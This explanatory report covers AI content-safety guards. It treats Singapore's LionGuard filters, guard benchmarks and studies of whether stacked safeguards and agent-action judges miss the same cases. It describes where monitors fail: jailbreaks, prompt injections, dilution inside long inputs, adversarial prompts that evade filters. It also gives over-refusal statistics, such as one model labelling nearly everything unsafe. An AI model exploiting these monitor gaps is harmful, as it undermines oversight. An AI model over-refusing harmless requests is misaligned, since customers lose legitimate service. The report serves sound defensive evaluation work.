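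OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled the texts. The prompt explained Singlish slang and gave labelled examples. Foo and Khoo had also tried Meta's Llama 2 but dropped it because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. To train the basic safe-or-unsafe filter, they kept only the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.

They also hired 95 people who understood Singlish to label about 12,000 of the texts, with three people per text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe in only 53% of cases. When the people all agreed and the models all agreed, the two groups gave the same answer 94% of the time. The models can therefore apply the policy to clear cases, but this comparison leaves out the disputed ones.

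The filter uses an embedding model to convert each text into numbers, much as NVIDIA's toolkit does to match messages with examples, and a simple classifier to turn those numbers into a score. Foo and Khoo used BGE, an open embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so GovTech could run the whole filter on its own machines.

On texts held back from training, LionGuard scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.68, Jigsaw's Perspective 0.59 and Llama Guard 0.46. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard flagged 81% of the unsafe texts (its recall), and OpenAI's service flagged 56%. LionGuard also raised more false alarms. Of the texts it flagged, 63% were unsafe (its precision), compared with 74% for OpenAI's service.

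Based on those recall figures, LionGuard caught at least 25% of all unsafe texts that OpenAI's service missed (81 minus 56), measured against the full set of unsafe texts. Together, the two filters missed at most 19%. This is good evidence that a second filter adds something, but the same three language models labelled both LionGuard's training data and the test data. LionGuard was therefore trained to reproduce the kind of labels used to score it, while OpenAI's service was not.

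### LionGuard 2

GovTech replaced the filter in 2025. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of these have two severity levels.

The labelling instructions define hateful text as an attack on one of eight traits. Four come from Singapore's constitution (race, religion, descent and place of birth) and four from its guidelines on fair employment. Sexuality is not among them, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult, although the first LionGuard listed sexual orientation under hate. An agency that blocked hateful text but allowed insults would now let such abuse through, so a local policy can also be narrower than a general one.

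The training set has 26,207 texts, far fewer than before. It consists of 20,333 local comments, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The researchers compared six language models with six human annotators and chose the three that best matched the annotators: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They again discarded texts on which the three models disagreed.

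OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large converts each text into 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network scores them. For a category with two levels, the network gives the probability $p_1$ that the text reaches at least the first level and $p_2$ that it reaches the second, with the constraint

$$0 \le p_2 \le p_1 \le 1.$$

For instance, a call to burn down a temple is hate speech at the second level, so it must also count as discriminatory at the first. A separate output gives a single safe-or-unsafe score. The network takes up 3.2 megabytes, and GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

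### What GovTech still gets from developers

LionGuard 2 therefore depends on foundation-model developers for both its embeddings and its labels. GovTech wrote the categories and owns the classifier, so the developers don't decide what it blocks. But OpenAI controls the embedding model, and GovTech may have to retrain and retest the filter if OpenAI changes that model. Each message must also go to a server that runs OpenAI's model.

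Replacing OpenAI's embedding model would reduce accuracy. When Tan and colleagues tried five other embedding models, the best scored 64 out of 100 on a Singlish test where the OpenAI version scored 88. GovTech also offers a "Lite" version that uses Google's EmbeddingGemma. An agency can download that model and keep a fixed copy, which removes the risk of an unannounced change.

The embeddings also limit what local training can achieve. If OpenAI's model gives a slur and a harmless word almost the same numbers, the small network has little basis for distinguishing them. As with NVIDIA's guards, the filter can learn errors from its labels, though GovTech's definitions and slang glossary reduce that risk. Still, a chatbot built on an OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model might share some of LionGuard's gaps, and Tan and colleagues did not measure how many.

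### RabakBench

Members of the same team built a public benchmark, RabakBench, named after a Singlish word for "extreme". *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,341 Singlish texts, each also available in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some are forum comments or variations on them. The team got 293 others by having language models write texts until they found ones that an existing filter misjudged.

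The scores below are F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, here multiplied by 100.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | Tan and colleagues |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported | Tan and colleagues |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | Tan and colleagues |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | Tan and colleagues |
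| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | Tan and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 76.7 | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 83.3 | Chua and colleagues |

LionGuard 2 scored higher on Chinese and Malay than the products Tan and colleagues compared it with. Its scores for the two languages were 87.8 and 78.4, but the researchers' tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. On general English benchmarks, it performed roughly as well as the other products.

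GovTech's researchers and their university partners ran all these tests, and the benchmark favours LionGuard 2 in several ways. It uses the same categories as LionGuard 2's training data, and the same three models labelled both. The researchers used the automated attacks to look for mistakes by five filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also targeted the first LionGuard, but not LionGuard 2.

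F1 is also a poor guide to false alarms here, because 77% of the texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would score about 87 in each language, only slightly below LionGuard 2's result on Singlish. LionGuard 2 may flag fewer safe texts than such a filter, but an agency would need to know its false-alarm rate on ordinary messages before using it.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark for Southeast Asia, adds that RabakBench mostly reflects how people talk to each other on forums, not how they talk to a language model. The Tamil results need particular caution because native speakers rated the machine translations 2.5 out of 5 on average, and poor translation may explain some of the low scores.

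In a smaller test, Tan and colleagues compared six filters on 391 cases that native speakers wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, rather than on translations. LionGuard 2 classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for Azure's filter, and 79.5% of the Malay cases, compared with 70.5%. But it got only 40.7% of the Tamil cases right, compared with Azure's 66.7%, which left Azure slightly ahead overall.

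Newer general filters have also caught up with LionGuard 2, whose four RabakBench scores average 80.2. Chua and colleagues report averages of 82.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The two papers' scores for the same products differ by a few points, so these averages are best read as a tie.

### Local data and local policy

The strongest evidence for training on local data is a comparison of the same classifier design trained on different datasets. The classifier reached an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Training on both raised the score only slightly, to 81.5.

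Llama Guard 3 improved in much the same way, from 55.2 on the Singlish part of RabakBench as Meta released it to 89.8 after GovTech's researchers trained it further on Singlish data. Meta could presumably have made the same gain with the same data. A government agency may be more willing to collect such data, but its independence from the developer doesn't itself make the filter more accurate.

Machine-translated text was a poor substitute for local text. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model had removed or mistranslated some of the abuse.

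The effect of local policy is harder to separate. LionGuard 2 has a wide lead on RabakBench's milder level of misconduct, scoring 45.9 compared with 21.9 for Google's filter. This level includes swearing about a long queue, which many general services have no reason to block. On violence, LionGuard 2 scored 40.0, below Amazon's 56.5 and OpenAI's 57.7. Part of its overall lead may therefore come from enforcing a rule that its competitors don't have, and a bank that doesn't mind swearing would not benefit from that part.

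The result for gpt-oss-safeguard suggests that a written policy can help a lot. This filter takes its policy as an instruction, and Chua and colleagues used RabakBench's categories as the policy. It scored 81.7 on Singlish without any training on GovTech's data. They didn't report a run with a general policy, so how much the local policy helped is unknown.

Local knowledge doesn't settle every judgement either. Chua and colleagues criticise other filters for treating "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's metro, as serious self-harm, when Singaporeans often say it out of frustration. But their instructions to their labelling models list a student's remark about failing exams and jumping onto the track as an example of suicidal thoughts, at the milder level. A filter that flagged the remark as unsafe would be correct under those instructions.

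### How agencies get it

GovTech offers LionGuard to other public bodies through Sentinel, a shared filtering service. An agency's application sends Sentinel the text to check and the names of the filters to apply. Besides LionGuard, GovTech lists filters for prompt injection, off-topic requests and personal data, and says the service works with any language model. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, some filters are its own and others come from outside suppliers.

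Sentinel's thresholds are adjustable, so presumably the team building an application sets them. GovTech would then decide what counts as hateful, and the agency would decide how certain the filter must be before the application acts. It isn't clear whether GovTech sets a minimum that agencies must keep.

GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that GovTech's PlatformAI gives some agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel built in. This resembles Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models, except that GovTech doesn't profit when an agency uses the model more. But GovTech is part of the same government as the agencies it serves, so its filter is more independent of the developers than of the deployers.

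If developers can use several filters, GovTech advises them to choose precise ones, even if each catches less, and to stack them to catch more together. Stacking helps only if the filters miss different texts. The first LionGuard fit this advice poorly at its standard threshold, because it caught more than OpenAI's service but was less precise.

Little is public about how much agencies use LionGuard or Sentinel. In May 2025 GovTech labelled the service a proof of concept on its *Sentinel* page. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LionGuard 2 was already running on AI Guardian, the government platform that includes Sentinel. They called this practical use "at scale" but didn't say how many agencies or messages were involved.

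In 2026 GovTech was preparing to expand agencies' use of AI agents. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* describes planned checks for offensive language in the systems' inputs and outputs, along with rules that stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders. Those rules don't require understanding Singlish, but the language checks might use LionGuard. GovTech has not published figures on how many harmful or harmless messages LionGuard blocks in real use.

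## Tests of how much guard services catch and wrongly block

GovTech tested its filter on data that matched the filter's categories. Other researchers, most of whom don't sell guards, have run broader comparisons, and their scores for the same filter can differ widely. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 95% of harmful requests in one 2026 test and about half in another. The test data probably explain most of that gap, so a bank should check how closely a test resembles its own traffic before relying on the score.

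### What a small false-alarm rate does to real traffic

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard misses 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Stopped | 800 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 200 | 989,010 |

The guard stops 10,790 requests, and only about 7% of them are harmful. If $h$ is the harmful share of traffic, $d$ the share of harmful requests that the guard catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the harmful share of what it stops is

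$$\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.8}{0.001\times0.8+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.074.$$

On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, 99% of the requests the same guard blocked would be harmful, instead of 7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% figure even though the bank would refuse more than twelve harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. Miss and false-alarm rates are safer to compare because neither depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests.

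Whether 9,990 wrong refusals are too many depends on what the guard prevents. They would be hard to justify for stopping 800 people from swearing at a chatbot, but perhaps acceptable for stopping 800 attempts to empty other people's accounts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 customers a refusal without letting any more harmful requests through.

### The broadest current test

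*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were dedicated guards, such as Llama Guard 4, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to judge whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers sells guards, and the British government's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

For ordinary moderation they used 1,400 requests, 100 in each of eleven categories of harm and 300 harmless ones, and 1,300 requests paired with replies. They also tested jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take over the model. These are some of the leading results:

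| Task | System | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Requests | gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Replies | Ministral 3B (general model) | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Replies | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard, default setting | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (general model) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
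| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On ordinary moderation, the best dedicated guards caught about as much as the best general models, and dedicated guards typically ran about five times faster. Guards that wrongly blocked none of the 300 harmless requests may still make such errors in use. A guard that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of the same result, and that rate produced 9,990 refusals in the bank example. The researchers also left out borderline requests, which a real bank would have to handle.

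Jailbreaks were much harder to judge. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82% of harmless requests phrased as jailbreaks. The median dedicated detector flagged 50% of such requests, and the median general model flagged 14%. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless even when it is phrased as a jailbreak, but a bank that forbids any attempt to override its chatbot's instructions might want to block it anyway. Part of Lakera's 82% therefore reflects a different policy about what to block.

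Upgrading to a newer general model mostly reduced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, compared with 26% for Sonnet 4.5, but it caught only one percentage point more of the harmful ones. A bank that upgrades its judge model may therefore block fewer legitimate customer requests but miss about as many harmful ones.

The researchers also found that a test can be distorted when its examples were written by a model related to the one being tested. Mistral's Ministral 3B scored 97% in an early run in which another Mistral model had written the synthetic examples. The team suspected that Ministral was detecting the other model's style, so they used an unrelated model to paraphrase those examples. Ministral's score then fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Neither this test nor the others below measures whether two guards miss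 the same cases.

### Earlier tests of commercial products

An earlier version of the benchmark was much less favourable to dedicated guards. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. They tested NVIDIA's NeMo with GPT-3.5 as the judge. It caught about 86% of plainly harmful prompts and 80% of disguised ones, and flagged 19% of harmless prompts. GPT-4 with a simple instruction caught about 87% of both kinds and flagged 1.5%. (The paper's summary table seems to have two column headings swapped. These figures follow the scores it gives for each category of harm.)

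NeMo's result reflects GPT-3.5 and its prompt more than NVIDIA's toolkit. A bank that used the toolkit with a current guard model would get a different score and would have to run its own test to find it.

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh found 13 security tools on the market as of August 2024 but tested only 7, because makers of closed products didn't take part. They built a set of 500 prompts, 76% of them malicious, aimed at four applications, including a personal-finance chatbot with access to the user's bank details.

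Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's detector for attempts to override a model's instructions, missed 64% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard missed 50% and flagged 6%. When the researchers put the application's own instructions in front of each prompt, Azure missed 52% with almost the same false-alarm rate, while Lakera missed 29% but flagged 14% of harmless prompts. A deployer can therefore change a guard's error rates by changing how much of the conversation it sends to the guard.

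GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a baseline, had the highest accuracy when it judged the prompts alone, at 85%, even though it flagged 44% of harmless prompts. Those mistakes had a limited effect on its accuracy because three quarters of the test prompts were attacks. On the bank's traffic, it would refuse more than 400,000 harmless requests in every million.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited how five commercial services moderate hate speech, using more than five million queries. The main comparison took place in spring 2024, and a repeat that summer gave consistent results. The Amazon and Microsoft services were Amazon Comprehend and Azure Content Moderator, which are separate products from Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety. The table compares the services' results on openly hateful comments with their results on posts that mostly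 demean a group by implication.

| Service | Open hate: missed | Open hate: false alarms | Implied hate: missed | Implied hate: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Jigsaw's Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

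Google's service caught almost all open hate, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless comments. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. Such a filter could flag a customer's complaint that a branch was rude to her because she is Muslim, and miss an insult that doesn't name a group.

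*Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports nearly the same rates for Amazon, Google and Microsoft on two of these datasets. The two audits probably share test runs, so their agreement adds little evidence that the rates are accurate.

### When the guard's policy and the test's policy differ

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Azure AI Content Safety, Bedrock Guardrails and 17 other guards. They drew their categories of harm from more than 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and human resources. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from these documents, then had weakly safety-trained models write texts that broke each rule. For each harmful text, they also generated a harmless one on the same subject. The full set has more than 100,000 examples.

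| Share of harmful texts caught | Azure AI Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | IBM's Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 12.7% | 27.9% | 81.6% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 74.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 90.0% |

Azure's zero in finance is close to what Microsoft's documentation would lead a buyer to expect. The finance rules concern matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and a polite request for help hiding the source of some cash fits none of the filter's four categories of harm. A bank could add its own rules to either commercial product and would probably get a better result, so the table is better evidence of what the standard filters cover than of how well a configured one could work.

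False alarms were also a problem. If the finance data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, Bedrock's F1 score on that data implies that it flagged very roughly 12% of the harmless ones, and Granite Guardian's implies about 4%. Kang and colleagues found that misses were more common than false alarms across all the guards.

Their funding came mostly from American public agencies and foundations, but also from eBay and Virtue AI, an AI security company where two of the researchers work. The comparison included no Virtue AI guard, but the connection is still a reason to give this test slightly less weight than *BELLS-O* as an independent check.

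A mismatch of policies can also explain Qwen3Guard's two scores. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran the guard on 13 public datasets. On average, it missed 46% of what it should have flagged in each dataset. Several of the datasets consist of instructions hidden in documents or attempts to extract secret information. A guard that looks for categories of harmful content is unlikely to flag a hidden instruction to forward an email.

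*Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same trade-off in four dedicated guards. All had lower average false-alarm rates than the general models' mean of 33%, but they could miss more of the harms their documentation doesn't cover. A guard may therefore raise few false alarms because it is accurate, or only because its policy is narrow.

Familiar test prompts can also make a guard look better. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, and Qwen3Guard did best, with 85% of its verdicts correct. But the results for all ten changed substantially when he separated public benchmark prompts from new ones. Palit and Woods suspected that several tools had been trained on the older public dataset in their tests, because every tool detected attacks better on it.

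Researchers have also evaded several vendors' filters with specially designed prompts, so miss rates on ordinary test prompts understate how much a determined attacker could get through.

### Long inputs

Most guard tests use short texts, but customers paste in whole contracts and email threads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful or harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 open guard models, two of them in both strict and loose modes, for 15 sets of results.

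On average, the share of harmful texts that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless texts they correctly passed fell by only about one point, so a bank that monitored only complaints about wrong refusals would probably not notice that the guards were missing more harmful texts.

| Guard | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
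|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88% | 33% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron reasoning guard 4B | 77% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 7% |

To find the cause, the researchers filled other long texts with copies of the same harmful passage. The guards' average catch rate fell from 85% to 68% on these texts, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when Wikipedia text surrounded a single harmful passage. Length alone explains some of the loss, but most of it comes from dilution by neutral text. In the six guards they examined internally, the harmful passage received a smaller share of the model's attention as the neutral text grew, and the model favored the "unsafe" label less strongly.

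A deployer can counter this by splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one. With settings matched to the text's length, this method raised six guards' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks. But checking more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces and its errors were independent, it would have a 28% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless contract split into 32 pieces.

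Guards can also perform poorly on text from reasoning models. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, on the reasoning that models produce before they answer, and on final responses. PolyGuard 8B, one of the best, missed about 10% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9% of safe ones, but its F1 score was only 15 out of 100 on reasoning and 30 on final responses.

*TRACE* also shows that a guard's results on one test can be a poor guide to its results on another. Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates in *TRACE*. But on the shortest texts used by Chen and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 59% of harmful passages and flagged only 4% of harmless ones. Different labels, instructions or thresholds could each produce such a reversal.

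### Who can check a closed service

Outsiders can send test prompts to a commercial guard and count its errors, as long as the vendor sells or grants them access. They can't test a developer's in-house classifier in the same way. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic doesn't offer them as a separate product, and Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the big developers' internal monitoring. A bank therefore can't use any of the tests here to determine whether Bedrock Guardrails is better or worse than the filter Anthropic runs around Claude. The commercial services have worse published scores partly because more people have been able to test them.

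Vendors' own publications don't fill the gap. Of the five services in the hate-speech audit, only Amazon's disclosed what type of model it used. Vendors more readily publish good rankings. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the outside leaderboard GuardBench. That is a real achievement on an independent test, but a bank can't learn from a rank how many of its customers the guard would wrongly refuse. Waibl and colleagues also point to a public index of guards from the vendor Guardrails AI, in which the vendor's own products lead most categories.

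The bank can get better evidence from its own traffic. False alarms are easy to measure. In the worked example, staff who read 500 blocked messages would find about 463 harmless ones. Misses are much harder to measure because the 200 harmful requests that got through are scattered among 989,210 messages, so a random check would find about one in every 5,000 messages read. Testing with a prepared set of forbidden messages, like the one for the overlap test on Bedrock, is more practical. The set should match the languages and lengths customers use, and the bank should run it again after every update. This test measures misses only for the kinds of abuse the bank has thought of.

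Privacy rules or contracts can forbid staff to read customers' messages, so a bank may know what the guard decided but not whether it was right. *CorrectGuard*, a paper by three authors at Microsoft, proposes training a second model to predict whether the guard's verdict is correct, given the message and the verdict. The second model learns from public examples labelled by people and doesn't need access to the guard's internals.

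In the most successful version, GPT-5.4 received an instruction and ten labelled examples. Faulkner and colleagues always tested it on a dataset it had seen no examples from, to imitate unfamiliar traffic. One version of Granite Guardian gave the right verdict 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether that verdict was right 84% of the time. With Qwen3Guard the gain was smaller, from 68% to at most 79%, and appeared in only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the setup.

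They also tested a stricter arrangement in which even the second model is not allowed to read the message. Software removes personal data, converts the text into 3,072 ones and zeros, and adds random noise. A small classifier then works from the result. This was at most three percentage points better than relying on the guard alone, and slightly worse for Qwen3Guard.

The proposal is promising for finding datasets on which a guard fails badly, but base rates limit what it can do in production. The bank's guard in the worked example is right on about 99% of requests and makes 10,190 errors in a million. A checker that was right 84% of the time would make 160,000 errors on the same number of requests. In the paper's experiments, too, the gains shrank as the guards got better. The experiments used three open guards as stand-ins for closed services, so nobody yet knows how well the method would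 work on Azure's or Amazon's filters. A bank that is allowed to send its messages to GPT-5.4 for a second opinion could also use GPT-5.4 as a second guard, if the added delay and cost are acceptable.

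## Experiments on whether separate safeguards fail together

A bank can't work out from two guards' separate miss rates how many harmful requests will get past both. For example, GovTech's figures for the first LionGuard and OpenAI's moderation service show only that the share of unsafe texts that both missed was between 0 and 19%. Two 2026 studies measured this kind of overlap for safeguards around language models, and other researchers have looked for shared errors in the models themselves.

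### The joint miss rate

For a large set of cases that two safeguards should both stop, let $X_1$ be 1 when the first safeguard misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define $X_2$ the same way for the second. The averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$, a number between −1 and 1, times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gives

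$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, only $p_1p_2$ is left. People who multiply the miss rates of stacked safeguards are assuming that $\rho$ is 0.

Two of the Claude judges in Yang's study of agent actions each missed 59 of the 560 actions they should have blocked, or 10.5%. Multiplying predicts that both would miss 1.1%, about 6 actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. Solving the formula for the correlation gives

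$$\rho = \frac{0.0518-0.0111}{0.1054\times0.8946}\approx0.43.$$

When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time. Adding the second judge still cut the number of missed actions from 59 to 29. If the judges' errors had been independent, about a fifth as many actions would have been missed by both.

The bank's guard in the earlier traffic example missed 200 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the bank adds a second guard that also misses 20%, 40 requests get past both when the errors are independent, about 109 when $\rho$ is 0.43, and all 200 when the two guards miss the same requests.

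The correlation can be misleading when the miss rates differ. Suppose one guard misses 5% of cases, another misses 20%, and the weaker guard misses everything the better one misses. The weaker guard then adds nothing, yet $\rho$ is only 0.46, because the correlation can reach 1 only when the two rates are equal. Looking at the joint miss rate alongside the correlation is safer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

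Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate programmers write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method improves reliability only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently prepared versions of a program failed independently. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to a summary by the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent errors at the 99% confidence level. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the versions came from two universities and that each was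 extremely reliable on its own, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem the programmers were given, so the experiment doesn't show how much mistakes will overlap elsewhere. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that programmers working apart will necessarily make separate mistakes.

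### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

Yang asked the same question about the checks on AI agents. The study used 1,119 proposed actions, mostly commands and code. Of these, 560 were labeled for blocking, 379 as harmless and 180 as deserving only a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the error counts. The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four main judges were three Claude models and a model recorded as GPT-5.5. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered two of the three collections of actions.

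Each layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the action to a human. Yang therefore counted misses both leniently, with "review" as a catch, and strictly, with "review" as a miss because nothing has yet stopped the action. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% on the lenient count and 9.8% on the strict one. Switching between the counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. The strict count is the more appropriate one for a bank where nobody reads the review queue.

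To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converted each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}.$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would let through the same share of actions. For the two Claude judges that each missed 10.5%, the result is $\ln 0.0518/\ln 0.1054$, or 1.32. Two independent judges would score 2. If one judge missed only actions that the other also missed, the pair would score 1 if their miss rates were equal and somewhat more otherwise.

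These are the results on the strict count:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Actions that every layer missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22 to 1.32 | 35 to 53 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.34 to 1.44 | 27 to 32 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |

The rule layer with any single judge let through fewer actions than all four judges together, probably because the rules match text patterns instead of relying on a model's interpretation. They can therefore catch a dangerous command that every judge classifies as harmless. On the lenient count, however, the four judges together missed only 5 actions, while the rules with a Claude judge missed 7 to 10. Some of the judges' extra catches were actions that GPT-5.5 had referred to a human, though the experiment included no human to review them.

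Yang also measured what each possible addition would catch that a panel of three judges had missed. On the strict count, the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the actions that a panel had let through, depending on the panel's members, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it still caught two or three that each panel had let through. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it shares fewer failures with the rest. The 50-pattern list is a small example, though two or three extra catches would hardly justify much expense.

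### Changing vendors made little difference

In the table, GPT-5.5 looks slightly more independent of the Claude judges than they are of each other. Yang doesn't trust this difference because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an archive with no record of the model version, settings or date. Whoever collected them had also submitted the actions 90 at a time.

The DeepSeek verdicts are better evidence, because Yang submitted each action separately and logged which model answered every request. DeepSeek's pairings with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34 on the strict count, almost the same range as the pairs of Claude judges. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies and whose verdicts were collected separately, scored 1.26. DeepSeek and the rule layer scored 1.83. Yang therefore reports no cross-vendor advantage in the cleanly collected data.

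If both companies' filters are general chat models prompted to judge, a bank that hires the second company may gain a separate enforcer that still tends to fail when the first one does. The study didn't test judges that a vendor had trained specifically as guards, so its results may not apply to products such as NVIDIA's guard models.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but according to the logs, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the log was the only sign of the change. A deployer that picks two different models for diversity needs to check which models actually answer.

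### How far Yang's result extends

The rule layer and all three collections come from AgentTrust, Yang's own project. The project team tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after finding failures in another. On those two collections, the rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions. On the third, which covers areas the default rules don't target, such as cloud permissions and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if a layer with that miss rate made errors completely independently of the safeguard paired with it, it would let through about half of the dangerous actions the other safeguard missed.

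The difference between rule-and-judge pairs and pairs of judges is clear when all the data are combined, but less so within each collection, where the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of them. The rule-and-judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than the pairs of judges.

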